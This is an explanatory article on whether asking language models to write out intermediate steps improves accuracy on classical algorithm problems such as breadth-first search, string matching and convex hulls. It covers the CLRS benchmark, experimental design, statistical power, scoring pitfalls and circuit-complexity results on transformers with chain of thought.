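# Asking language models to show their working on classical algorithm problems

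## Classical algorithms, direct answers and written working

A classical algorithm is a fixed textbook procedure that solves every case of some problem, such as finding the shortest route through a network or locating a word in a long text. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People give these models algorithm problems from homework and larger programming jobs, and researchers use such problems because a short program can check the answers exactly. Prompts (the text users supply) often include an instruction to write out every intermediate step and run the procedure to its end. To test whether this instruction makes the final answer more accurate, researchers compare it with a prompt requesting only the answer.

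A model's *working* is the intermediate steps it writes before its final answer, and a *request for working* is an instruction to write them. A model may write working without a request, or omit it despite one. A *direct answer* is a final answer with no intermediate text before it, visible or hidden.

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. To produce one token, the network processes the whole text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* explains this loop plainly. When a model works on an algorithm problem, each token it writes therefore becomes part of the input for every later token.

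The network also has a fixed number of layers. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Show Your Work* that the computation behind a single output therefore cannot grow with the difficulty of the problem. One of their examples is 29 + 57. A model that writes only "86" has to work out the carry inside the network before it writes the 8. If it first writes that 9 plus 7 leaves 6 and carries 1, it can read the carry back when it adds the tens.

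### Breadth-first search, worked in full

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with edges joining some of them. Breadth-first search visits the nodes in order of their distance from a starting node. It keeps a queue, a list in which the first node to enter is the first to leave. At each step it removes the node at the front of the queue and checks its neighbours. It adds each neighbour it has not seen before to the back of the queue and records the removed node as that neighbour's *parent*. The search ends when the queue is empty. Following the parents back from any node then traces a shortest path to the start.

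If every node is reachable, each one enters and leaves the queue once, and the search checks each edge twice, once from each end. Searching a graph with V nodes and E edges therefore takes V removals from the queue and 2E neighbour checks.

The example graph has five nodes, numbered 0 to 4, with edges 0-1, 0-2, 1-3, 2-3 and 3-4. The search starts from node 0, which by convention is its own parent. It checks neighbours in numerical order, and a question mark stands for a parent not yet known.

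| Node removed | Neighbours checked | Queue afterwards | Parents of nodes 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | [0] | [0, ?, ?, ?, ?] |
| 0 | 1 new, 2 new | [1, 2] | [0, 0, 0, ?, ?] |
| 1 | 0 seen, 3 new | [2, 3] | [0, 0, 0, 1, ?] |
| 2 | 0 seen, 3 seen | [3] | [0, 0, 0, 1, ?] |
| 3 | 1 seen, 2 seen, 4 new | [4] | [0, 0, 0, 1, 3] |
| 4 | 3 seen | [] | [0, 0, 0, 1, 3] |

That table, in whatever layout, is the full working: five removals and ten neighbour checks. The direct answer to the same problem is fifteen characters long:

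[0, 0, 0, 1, 3]

The fourth number is 1 because node 1 left the queue before node 2. A model that writes the working already has that order in its text when it produces the final list, while a model that answers directly has to produce the 1 without a written record of the queue. The list is already complete when node 3 leaves the queue, and the last row changes nothing. A model that stopped one step early would still give the right answer, so a correct list does not prove that the model ran the procedure to its end.

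Node 3 could also have had node 2 as its parent. Both possible parents are one edge from the start, and a search that took node 2 first would end with [0, 0, 0, 2, 3], which gives paths of the same lengths. A program that compares the model's list with a single stored list will mark this second version wrong, although it is a valid breadth-first search. The prompt can prevent this by stating a rule for ties, or the scorer can check whether the parents form a valid search tree. Otherwise, some of the measured errors will be valid answers that broke ties differently.

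### String matching and the convex hull

String matching means finding where a short string, the pattern, occurs inside a longer one, the text. The naive method lines the pattern up with the start of the text and compares character by character. At the first mismatch, it moves the pattern one place to the right and starts again. With a pattern of m characters and a text of n, the worst case takes on the order of m × n comparisons. Knuth, Morris and Pratt (1977) gave a bad case in *Fast Pattern Matching in Strings*, with the pattern aaaaaaab and a text of fourteen a's and a final b. The method tries the pattern at eight positions and makes eight comparisons at each, for a total of 64.

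Their own method, now known as Knuth-Morris-Pratt, never moves backwards in the text. Before the scan, it computes a table from the pattern alone, showing how far the pattern can safely slide after a mismatch at each position. Suppose the pattern is abcabcacab and its first seven characters match but the eighth does not. The matched stretch, abcabca, ends in abca, and the pattern also begins with abca, so the pattern can slide three places and the comparison resumes at its fifth character. The table takes on the order of m steps to build, and the scan takes at most 2n, or 30 for the fifteen-character text above. The run is shorter than the naive one, but a wrong entry in the table can cause errors in every step that depends on it.

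The third procedure, Jarvis's march, finds the convex hull of a set of points in the plane, which is the smallest convex polygon that contains them all. In his lecture notes *Convex Hulls*, Jeff Erickson describes the hull as the shape of a string wrapped around nails driven in at the points. Jarvis's march imitates this wrapping. It starts at the leftmost point, which must be a corner of the hull. From the current corner p, it finds the point q for which every other point lies to the left of the line from p to q. That point becomes the next corner, and the march continues until it returns to the starting point.

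Deciding whether a point lies to the left or the right takes a little algebra, the *cross-product test*. For points p = (a, b), q = (c, d) and r = (e, f), the quantity to compute is

(c − a)(f − b) − (d − b)(e − a).

The path from p to q to r turns left if the cross product of q − p and r − p is positive and right if it is negative. If it is zero, the three points lie on one line. The slides of the University of Cambridge's *Geometric Algorithms* use p = (2, 1), q = (4, 2) and r = (3, 4), which gives 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, a left turn. With r at (3, 0) instead, the result is 2 × (−1) − 1 × 1 = −3, a right turn.

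Jarvis's march passes over all the points to find each corner of the hull, so n points with h corners take on the order of n × h tests. For twenty points, that is about 80 tests if the hull has four corners and about 400 if every point is a corner. Each test involves two multiplications, whereas breadth-first search needs only look-ups, so a model can make arithmetic errors as well as bookkeeping errors. Scoring should accept a list that starts at any corner and runs in either direction, because all these lists describe the same polygon.

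### The CLRS benchmark

Much of the research on these problems draws on *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022), which takes its name and material from *Introduction to Algorithms*, the textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein. The paper starts with 94 algorithms and data structures and keeps thirty algorithms, including breadth-first search, both string matchers and Jarvis's march. It excludes problems with no known fast exact solution, because the benchmark needs correct answers for large inputs. It also excludes tasks whose answer is a number, because the score would then depend on how a network represents numbers. The shortest-path tasks therefore require each node's parent rather than its distance.

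The benchmark is a program that can generate any number of new problems at any size. Each problem has an input, a trace and an output. For a graph search, the input is the graph and the starting node, and the output is the list of parents. The trace, which Veličković and colleagues call "hints", is the series of intermediate states that the algorithm passes through. A *reference trace* is a correct trace, produced by running the algorithm as a program. For naive string matching, the trace records where the current attempt starts and which two characters are being compared. For insertion sort on [5, 2, 4, 3, 1], it runs through [2, 5, 4, 3, 1], [2, 4, 5, 3, 1] and [2, 3, 4, 5, 1] to [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. Any other correct sorting algorithm would produce the same output, so only the trace can distinguish them.

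The benchmark breaks ties by choosing the lower-numbered node, so its answer for node 3 in the example above is parent 1. The alternative list would not match that answer.

Its traces differ somewhat from what a student would write on paper because Veličković and colleagues designed them for graph neural networks, which can examine all the nodes at once. They compressed any loop that such a network can do in a single step. For breadth-first search, for example, they report that the number of hints grows more slowly than the input, whereas the table above has a row for every node. A model's working can therefore be entirely correct without matching the reference trace line by line. Later researchers adapted the collection for language models. In *Benchmarking ChatGPT on Algorithmic Reasoning*, McLeish, Schwarzschild and Goldstein (2024) posed the problems to ChatGPT in words and without the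 hints. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) presents the inputs, traces and outputs as text.

### How requests for working arose

The first step relied more on training models to show their working than on asking them to. Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate results in a *scratchpad* before giving the answer. In one experiment, the models learned addition from numbers of up to eight digits and were then tested on numbers of nine and ten digits. Models trained without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while among those trained with one, larger models did better. A model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) also evaluated polynomials after seeing only four examples in its prompt. It got 8.8% right directly and 20.1% with a scratchpad. After training on just 374 real Python tasks, however, models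 predicted the programs' output correctly 10% of the time directly and 5% with a scratchpad. The scratchpad did better only when there was more training data. Models seem to need to know how to write out steps before doing so helps them.

Soon afterwards, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write out their reasoning without training them to do so. They put eight solved problems into the prompt, each with its reasoning in ordinary language, and the model imitated the format. Including a few solved examples in the prompt is called *few-shot* prompting. They called the written reasoning a *chain of thought*, a term still in use. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM model solved 18% when the examples gave only answers and 57% when they included reasoning. The gains appeared only in models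 of around 100 billion parameters or more, and on single-step problems they were very small or negative.

Wei and colleagues also tried two alternatives. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of its reasoning. In the other, it gave its answer before its reasoning. Both did about as well as answering directly, which suggests that the content of the steps mattered and that they had to come before the answer.

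Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples from the prompt, making it *zero-shot*. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step", then fed the model's response back to it with a second phrase asking for the answer. An OpenAI model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The request for working in today's prompts comes directly from this method.

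The gain that Kojima and colleagues measured from written working also depended on the phrase they used to draw out the answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7% without working and 54.8% with it. When they changed only that phrase, the scores became 54.3% and 52.3%. A score of 12.7% is far below what guessing would give, so the original phrase probably often failed to draw out a yes or a no. On a task closer to a classical algorithm, keeping track of a coin through four possible flips, the same change cut the gain from 79 points to 34, which is still a large effect.

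Neither of these two studies of prompting included a graph search or a convex hull, and "step by step" doesn't specify what the steps should contain. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a scratchpad, which stores earlier results for later steps to reuse, from a chain of thought, which mentions such values in passing without managing them. In breadth-first search, a scratchpad would list the queue after every removal, while a chain of thought might only state that the search now moves on to node 2. Neither format checks that each state follows from the one before.

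### Reasoning models

Since 2024, developers have trained some language models, called *reasoning models*, to write long working before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first to reach a wide public. During training, the model typically makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or coding tasks with tests. Training then adjusts the network so that the kinds of text that led to correct answers become more likely. Nobody needs to supply worked solutions. Long working, with checks and fresh starts, becomes common because it raises the share of correct answers.

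Many products hide this working or show only a summary of it. If a user gives a reasoning model the five-node graph and asks for only the parent list, the model may write several hundred hidden tokens about the queue before it returns [0, 0, 0, 1, 3]. In that case, the reply only looks like a direct answer. The wording of the prompt cannot guarantee a direct answer, so a researcher who wants one needs a setting that turns the hidden working off or a model that writes none.

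## How the effect of asking for working is measured

Suppose a model solves 50% of a set of graph problems, and 60% once the prompt also tells it to write out every step. It is tempting to credit the steps with the extra ten points. But the model may have written steps under the first prompt too, or reasoned out of sight under both, and the second prompt may have described the algorithm as well as asking for steps. A comparison has to keep four things apart:

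- the request for working, a sentence in the prompt that the experimenter controls completely;
- the working that the model actually writes, which the experimenter can only encourage or obstruct;
- hidden reasoning, which depends largely on a setting outside the prompt;
- a supplied procedure, such as "remove the node at the front of the queue, then check its neighbours in numerical order".

An *algorithmic prompt* states the procedure, either as rules or through fully worked examples. The distinction between algorithmic and other prompts is not sharp, because even the words "breadth-first search" supply some of the procedure to a model trained on many descriptions of it.

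The *gain from working* is a model's accuracy when it writes working minus its accuracy when it answers directly, on the same problems. This is the relevant measure for whether models need written steps at all. Deciding whether to add a request for working to a prompt requires the *effect of the request*, which is accuracy with the request minus accuracy without it. The two measures agree only if the model writes working exactly when the prompt asks for it. Accuracy here means *final-answer accuracy*, the share of problems whose last output is correct, whatever the steps before it. The accuracy of the steps is measured and reported separately.

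### Why a plain prompt is not a direct-answer baseline

Models often show their working without being asked. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, checked 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning in the condition that was supposed to get a direct answer. They then ran 29 freely downloadable models on mathematics and logic questions with two baselines. In one, the models were prompted for only the final answer. In the other, which they call the forced baseline, the software wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the model off after 16 more tokens.

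When the prompt gave no instruction about working, every reply to the school mathematics problems of GSM8K was longer than 16 tokens. When the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", a third of the replies still were. A model acting as judge read a sample of the replies to prompts that asked for the answer alone. It found at least one real reasoning step in 63% of the long replies on GSM8K, compared with at most 1% of the short ones. Some long replies only restated the question.

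A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let C be accuracy with working, F the accuracy of forced direct answers, and w the share of baseline replies that contain working anyway. If those replies score like C and the rest like F, the baseline scores wC + (1 − w)F, and the measured gain is

C − [wC + (1 − w)F] = (1 − w)(C − F).

If w is 1, the measured gain is zero however much the working helps. The most accurate model that Ariel and colleagues tested, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, came close to this. On competition mathematics, it gained 16.0 points from working when compared with forced answers. When the prompt asked for the answer alone, it still answered at length in 79% of cases. With w at 0.79, the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, over the answer-only prompt, and the measured gain was 2.7. Models also wrote more on harder questions, so their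 answers to the answer-only prompt were least direct on the problems where working might matter most.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, found that models can still reason in their replies when their reasoning mode is off. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found explicit inference in 99.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's replies to open-ended mathematics questions with its reasoning mode off. They also rewrote the same numerical questions in different formats for Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off. The model gave a bare answer 62.5% of the time when it had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, 10.5% of the time with multiple choice, and never when it had to produce the number itself. A parent list or a convex hull is an open-ended answer, so a plain prompt for a classical algorithm is probably about as far from a direct-answer condition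 as a prompt can be.

Forcing a model to answer without working can make the gain from working look too large, whereas only asking it to do so usually makes the gain look too small. When Lei and colleagues supplied the opening of the answer to four models, accuracy on the open-ended questions fell from 83.8% to 32.8%. Some of that drop may not come from missing working, because some replies left the answer box empty or unclosed, and others put reasoning inside it. Starting a model's reply for it is also unusual, and Ariel and colleagues found one model whose answers changed oddly when they did this.

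The 16-token limit would also fail on many classical algorithms, because the answer alone can exceed it. Printing the sorted order of sixteen indices, for example, takes more than 16 tokens. Ariel and colleagues had a similar problem with a set of questions whose answers were often long names. Their correction stopped working there because length no longer separated reasoning from plain answers. For algorithm problems, the limit has to depend on the length of the correct answer.

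### What McLeish and colleagues asked for

*Benchmarking ChatGPT on Algorithmic Reasoning*, the study closest to the subject, shows how hard it can be to isolate the request for working. McLeish and colleagues gave all thirty CLRS tasks to a version of GPT-4 with a *code interpreter*, a tool that lets a model write a program, run it and read the result. Their bubble sort prompt names the algorithm, lists sixteen decimal numbers and asks for the order of their indices. The four sentences that follow also appear, with small changes, in the other prompts the paper prints.

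"I cannot run code" comes first and refers to the user. It is probably meant to stop the model from handing over a program for the user to run, but it does not forbid the model from running one itself.

The next instruction in the prompt is to "show as much work as possible, at least the first step", and to keep going until the list is sorted. This is the request for working, but a model can meet its stated minimum by writing out one step. The instruction to keep going doesn't require the full run to appear in the text, so a Python program that finishes the sort would satisfy it.

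The second-to-last sentence of the prompt requires the final line to contain the solution, which makes scoring easier. The last sentence, "If this is from running code, you should restate the output in our conversation," allows for the possibility that the model will run code. The prompts for both string matchers and for Jarvis's march also specify what the first block of Python should contain, if the model writes any.

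The Quick Sort reply printed in the paper shows that a model can respond to these instructions with written working that contributes hardly any of the answer. Quick Sort picks one element, the pivot, moves smaller elements to its left and larger ones to its right, and repeats this on each side. GPT-4 took the last number, 0.01178, as its pivot, wrote out two comparisons, stated that the rest went the same way, and moved the pivot to the front. All of this was correct, but 0.01178 is the smallest number in the list, so the partition fixed the place of only one element out of sixteen. After this first step, GPT-4 said it would implement the full algorithm in Python, ran the program, and reported the right order.

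GPT-4 did better on 24 of the thirty tasks than specialist graph neural networks that other researchers had trained on them. McLeish and colleagues break down the outcomes from ten examples per task in each of two sets, a training set of smaller problems and a test set of larger ones. With ten examples, a score can only change in steps of ten points, and a score of 50% has a standard error (the typical distance between a measured score and the true one) of about 16 points. The ranking on any single task is therefore uncertain. The overall result is much more certain, because if every task were a coin toss, GPT-4 would win 24 or more of the thirty about once in 1,400 tries.

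But this result is for GPT-4 with a Python interpreter, and McLeish and colleagues credit the interpreter for it. They supplied the largest arrays as files because these did not fit in the model's input, and this must have favoured code even more. Two open models without an interpreter, Llama 2 and Zephyr, did much worse, though they differed from GPT-4 in many other ways.

Every prompt asked the model to show its working, and GPT-4 always had the interpreter, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the request helped, hurt or did nothing. The experiment wasn't designed to measure that, and it would be a mistake to cite the 24 wins as evidence that showing work makes models better at algorithms.

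### One problem out of twenty-one

*GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on each of 63 graph theory problems twice, once with only the question and once with an instruction to reason step by step before answering. The problems come mostly from university courses. Twenty-one of them concern algorithms and structure: finding distances by breadth-first search and components by depth-first search, identifying cut vertices, and encoding trees as sequences of numbers.

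On the 21 problems, GPT-5 went from 12 correct answers (57.1%) to 13 (61.9%). Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also improved modestly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 did not.

GPT-5 is a reasoning model, and it ran at its default reasoning effort, medium, in both conditions. The plain prompt also did not limit visible working. The comparison therefore measures what asking for working adds when the model is already reasoning. Its result, one problem, is not an estimate of the gain from working.

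Nor is it clear that the request caused the change. Nader and colleagues reran every problem that a model had got wrong under the plain prompt, three more times, with the same prompt. Of 71 wrong answers on the algorithm problems, 50 were wrong again all three times, and the other 21 came right at least once. For GPT-5 and Mistral together, subtracting the other models' figures from the total leaves 24 wrong answers, of which only 11 were wrong every time. With these two models, then, more than half of the errors went away at least once with no change of prompt. (Mistral's reruns used a more random sampling setting than its first run, which probably inflates this somewhat.)

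### How many problems a comparison needs

Chance enters in two ways. Another set of 21 problems might have been easier or harder for the model, and another run on the same problems might have gone differently. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. For answers marked right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is then √(p(1 − p)/n). For GPT-5 under the plain prompt this gives

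√(0.571 × 0.429 / 21) ≈ 0.108,

or about 11 points. If the two conditions had used separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference would be √(10.8² + 10.6²), about 15 points. A 95% confidence interval for the 4.8-point difference would then run from roughly −25 to +34 points. That range includes a request that does serious harm and one that transforms the model.

The same reasoning tells an experimenter how many problems to use. The usual aim is to detect a real effect 80% of the time while raising a false alarm 5% of the time. For two separate sets of problems with one answer to each, Miller's formula reduces to

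n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and d is the difference between them. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. To detect a rise from 57.1% to 62.1%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.480 / 0.0025, or about 1,500 problems in each condition. GTBench has 21. Because d is squared, detecting a gain of 20 points takes about a sixteenth as many problems as a gain of five, so a small study can reveal a large effect but not a small one.

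Pairing, or using the same graphs under both prompts, reduces the number of problems needed. Some graphs are easy under any prompt and some are hopeless, so giving each condition its own graphs adds noise to the difference. Pairing removes this noise, and only problems whose result changes carry information about the effect. Let b be the share of problems that go from wrong to right with the request, and c the share that go from right to wrong. The gain is b − c, and the variance of a single problem's change is b + c − (b − c)². Detecting a gain of five points takes about 780 problems, each posed under both prompts, if b is 15% and c is 10%, and about 460 if b is 10% and c is 5%.

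GTBench used the same problems in both conditions, so the paired calculation is the right one for it. McNemar's exact test compares the number of changes in each direction with what a fair coin would produce. (Nader and colleagues used it elsewhere in their paper, on modified versions of nine problems.) GPT-5's net gain of one problem could mean one improvement and no losses, or five improvements and four losses. Either way, the test gives a p-value of 1, which means no evidence of an effect. Reaching the conventional 5% level would take at least six improvements with no losses, a gain of 29 percentage points on 21 problems.

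Testing a model on new problems reduces the variance of its score more than repeating the same ones. In an example from Miller where difficulty is evenly spread, answering each question twice and averaging cuts the variance by a third, while using the extra runs on new questions would cut it by half. For a textbook algorithm there is rarely a reason to repeat problems, because a program can easily generate new ones. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* uses five new sets of 125 problems for every algorithm and size. With 625 problems, the standard error of a single score is two points or less.

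Answers from repeated runs are not independent observations, though it is tempting to count them that way. Ten answers about one graph, whether to the same question or to ten different ones, provide less information than one answer about each of ten graphs. Miller recommends treating each such group as a cluster when computing the standard error. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, this made the standard error three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Free tools now do these calculations. One is *evalci* (2026), a Python library that estimates how many questions are needed and can allow for the overlap in difficulty between two conditions.

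### Scoring

Testing more problems reduces random error but does not correct bias in the scoring rule. Even when the same rule scores outputs with and without working, it can make more mistakes on one group than the other, because outputs with working are longer, differently formatted and more often incomplete.

The simplest scoring rule is exact match. The CLRS-Text scorer takes the last list in the output and compares it, character by character, with the stored answer, so a parent list with fifteen of sixteen entries right scores zero. This works well where only one answer is possible, but ties can produce several, like the two valid parent lists for the five-node graph. McLeish and colleagues followed the CLRS convention of taking the lowest-numbered node and marked other valid searches as wrong. They left the convention out of their prompts because they feared that GPT-4 would also apply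 it to the order of the queue. Such scoring could well favour asking for working. A model that writes out the search will tend to check neighbours in numerical order and reach the stored answer, while a model that answers directly may name another valid parent. Some of the measured gain would then come from following the convention.

On task scheduling, GPT-4 often solved the problem by a different method from the one the prompt named, and McLeish and colleagues marked those answers wrong. This is reasonable for testing whether a model follows a named procedure, but it undercounts how often the model solves scheduling problems. Their prompt for Jarvis's march, however, asks for the hull's points in ascending order of index. This removes the ambiguity about where the list starts and which way it runs, but it also removes the order in which the march found the corners, so any hull algorithm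 would score equally well.

A program has to find an answer before it can mark it. Ariel and colleagues scored their results once with a strict rule, which accepted an answer only in the required format, and once with a rule that also accepted correct answers in other formats. One large Qwen model, asked for a direct answer on GSM8K, left out the required box in 31,129 of 38,251 outputs. Under the strict rule, nearly all of those would have counted as errors in the direct condition, which would have inflated the measured gain from working. Kojima and colleagues' StrategyQA scores shifted when they changed one phrase, which points to the same weakness. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) took more care than most. They adapted their answer-finding program to each model and dataset to keep unreadable outputs rare, and checked that answers came early in the replies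 that were supposed to be direct.

Length limits, by contrast, can bias the comparison against working. Working can run to thousands of tokens, so a limit that never affects a direct answer may cut it off. Dropping the unfinished outputs biases the result too. If 60 of 100 outputs finish and 54 of those are right, accuracy is 90% among the finished outputs but 54% over all the problems. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) also reports that reasoning which finishes early is disproportionately correct, so the finished outputs are not a fair sample. An unfinished output should count as wrong, because the user didn't get an answer, and the experimenter should report how many there were and try a higher limit.

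The opposite error can also occur when a scorer takes the last list in an unfinished output, which may be an intermediate state. In the five-node example, a run cut off just before its last row would score as correct.

Some studies use another language model to mark the answers. GPT-4o marked all of GTBench's algorithm problems, although they all have fixed reference answers. Nader and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of one human expert using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.62 for the plain prompt and 0.58 when the prompt asked for working. To explain this small difference, they point to the longer answers, which give the judge more steps to verify. On graduate-level proofs, Gemini's answers grew from about 4,000 words to about 7,600 when the prompt asked for working. GPT-4o accepted none of these longer answers,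 while human experts accepted 18%. With a kappa near 0.6 on 21 problems, disagreement over a single answer could produce or cancel GPT-5's entire improvement. A short program can check a parent list or a hull without a language model as judge.

### A fair comparison

A design that separates the request, the working and the procedure needs four conditions on the same problems, with the code interpreter off throughout.

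| Condition | What the prompt adds to the problem | What the model may write |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | nothing | only the answer, which the software opens and limits to the length of a correct one |
| Plain | nothing | anything |
| Request | an instruction to write out every step | anything |
| Procedure | the same instruction, plus the rules of the algorithm | anything |

The plain and direct conditions differ only in what the model is free to write. The request score minus the direct score gives the gain from working, provided the model did write working when asked. The request score minus the plain score gives the effect of the request, which is the number a user needs. The procedure score minus the request score gives the effect of supplying the rules. Either all four prompts should name the algorithm or none should, and hidden reasoning should be off in all of them. According to Ariel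 and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer allow reasoning to be switched off. For those models, comparing the plain and request conditions still shows what asking for working adds to hidden reasoning, but the gain from working cannot be measured.

It is less clear whether the conditions should also use equal amounts of computation. Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would, for example by giving the direct condition several attempts and combining the answers. I would add that as a separate condition and keep the original direct one. A user who wants to know whether asking for working helps doesn't need the extra condition, but it matters to anyone asking whether written steps are the best use of the extra tokens.

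Choosing problem sizes requires a pilot run, because the gain from working will be close to zero if graphs are so small that direct answers are nearly always right, or so large that every condition fails. Testing several sizes in between shows where working starts to matter. About 800 problems at each size would usually be enough to detect a five-point gain in a paired comparison, and a generator can produce them in seconds. Each instruction should also be tested in several wordings. When Ariel and colleagues reworded the one sentence asking for the final answer, 13% of model pairs reversed their order by gain on GSM8K.

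For each pair of conditions, the results should include the number of problems that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, the share of replies that contained working, and the share that reached the length limit. Scoring should use a checker that accepts every valid answer, with a separate score for matching the named algorithm's own output. The plain condition is worth running twice, because any gap between two identical conditions is noise and gives an idea of how much of any other gap could be noise too.

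## The view that written steps supply computation a direct answer lacks

A model's fixed number of layers limits how many steps in a row it can carry out before giving a direct answer. Writing out the steps adds computation because the model uses all its layers again for each new token. On this view, that added computation is why showing the working helps, and a direct answer to a large enough problem will fail however well the model has learned the algorithm.

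The number of steps that must be done in sequence matters more than the total number of steps. For example, the edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. The textbook method fills in a grid, computing each cell from the cells above, to the left, and diagonally above and to the left. Two strings of twenty characters need 21 × 21 = 441 cells. But the cells on any diagonal from lower left to upper right do not depend on each other, so a computer that could fill in a whole diagonal at once would finish in 41 rounds.

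Transformers, the networks behind almost all language models, compute in this parallel way. Each layer processes every position in the text at once, but the layers run one after another. One layer may do the work of several rounds, and a better method may need fewer rounds, so a model with fewer layers than the 41 rounds may still be deep enough for the problem. Proving that no method fits within a model's layers requires complexity theory.

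### Which problems fit into a fixed number of layers

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the resources they need grow with the length of the input, n. For parallel computation, they study circuits built from simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output, which corresponds to running time if everything that can happen at once does. Growth is polynomial if it is no faster than some fixed power of n. Six classes matter here, from weakest to strongest:

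- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, using AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. These circuits cannot tell whether a long list of bits has an even or an odd number of ones.
- TC⁰ adds majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. With these, circuits can count, sort and multiply.
- NC¹ lets the depth grow with log n but allows only two inputs per gate. It covers everything a finite automaton can do, which is a machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of internal states.
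- L contains the problems that a program can solve with memory proportional to log n, enough to hold a few positions in the input.
- NL has the same memory limit but lets the program guess, so long as it can check the guess. One of its hardest problems is reachability, which asks whether a graph with one-way edges has a path from one given node to another.
- P contains everything a program can solve in polynomial time, including all the tasks in the CLRS benchmark.

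In the sequence of complexity classes AC⁰, TC⁰, NC¹, P, each class contains the ones before it. Mathematicians have proved that TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰. Nobody has proved that NC¹, or even P, is larger than TC⁰, though researchers widely expect it.

According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer without written steps inside TC⁰. If the usual conjectures hold, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can directly answer reachability questions for graphs of every size. This is a strong argument for having models write out their steps for breadth-first search, which must determine which nodes are reachable.

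The argument doesn't extend to string matching or the convex hull. A circuit can check every alignment of a pattern at the same time. It can also find the corners of a hull in parallel, because a point is a corner unless it lies in a triangle formed by three of the others. Both problems are therefore in TC⁰, and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that transformers of fixed depth can solve everything in TC⁰ if their width may grow polynomially. The required width could be large. For twenty points, the parallel method makes 19,380 triangle tests, while Jarvis's march makes at most about 400 cross-product tests. Written steps may still help on such problems because the method that needs less computation is serial, but the theorems don't prove that they must help.

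### What working adds

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how a transformer's computational power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering.

| Tokens of working, for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Only problems in L |
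| In proportion to n | Everything a finite automaton can do and more, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The table follows largely from a comparison with Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape one cell at a time. Anything a Turing machine can do in t steps, some transformer can do with t tokens of working. Conversely, a Turing machine can imitate a transformer that writes t tokens in roughly t² + n² steps.

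To prove the first half, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer in which each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. The transformer never copies out the tape. To read a cell, it uses attention (the part of each layer that fetches information from other positions) to find the last token that recorded a write there. The working for a breadth-first search could likewise list only the changes to the queue, provided the model can look back reliably. With this method, reachability takes at most on the order of n² tokens, and perhaps fewer.

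The construction assumes an idealised network. Its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, and each attention head averages evenly over the positions it selects and ignores the current one. The network also rescales chosen parts of its internal state, whereas standard designs rescale all of it. The upper limits in the table hold with or without these changes to the architecture, so they apply more directly to real models than the constructions do.

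Li and colleagues explain why a few tokens of working add little. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 allow only 1,024 different texts. A wide enough circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token follows correctly from those before it, so the model gains nothing by writing the tokens in sequence. If the length of the working grows only with log n, the number of possible texts stays polynomial and this method always works. If the length grows in proportion to n, the number of texts is exponential, so the same argument no longer applies.

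Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer can imitate any circuit of T gates with T tokens of working, though the theorem allows a different transformer for each input length. Each token is the output of one gate. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from the text, and the next layer combines them, so the transformer computes only one gate at a time, however deep the circuit is. This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that a row of dots failed as a substitute for written reasoning, since dots store no results.

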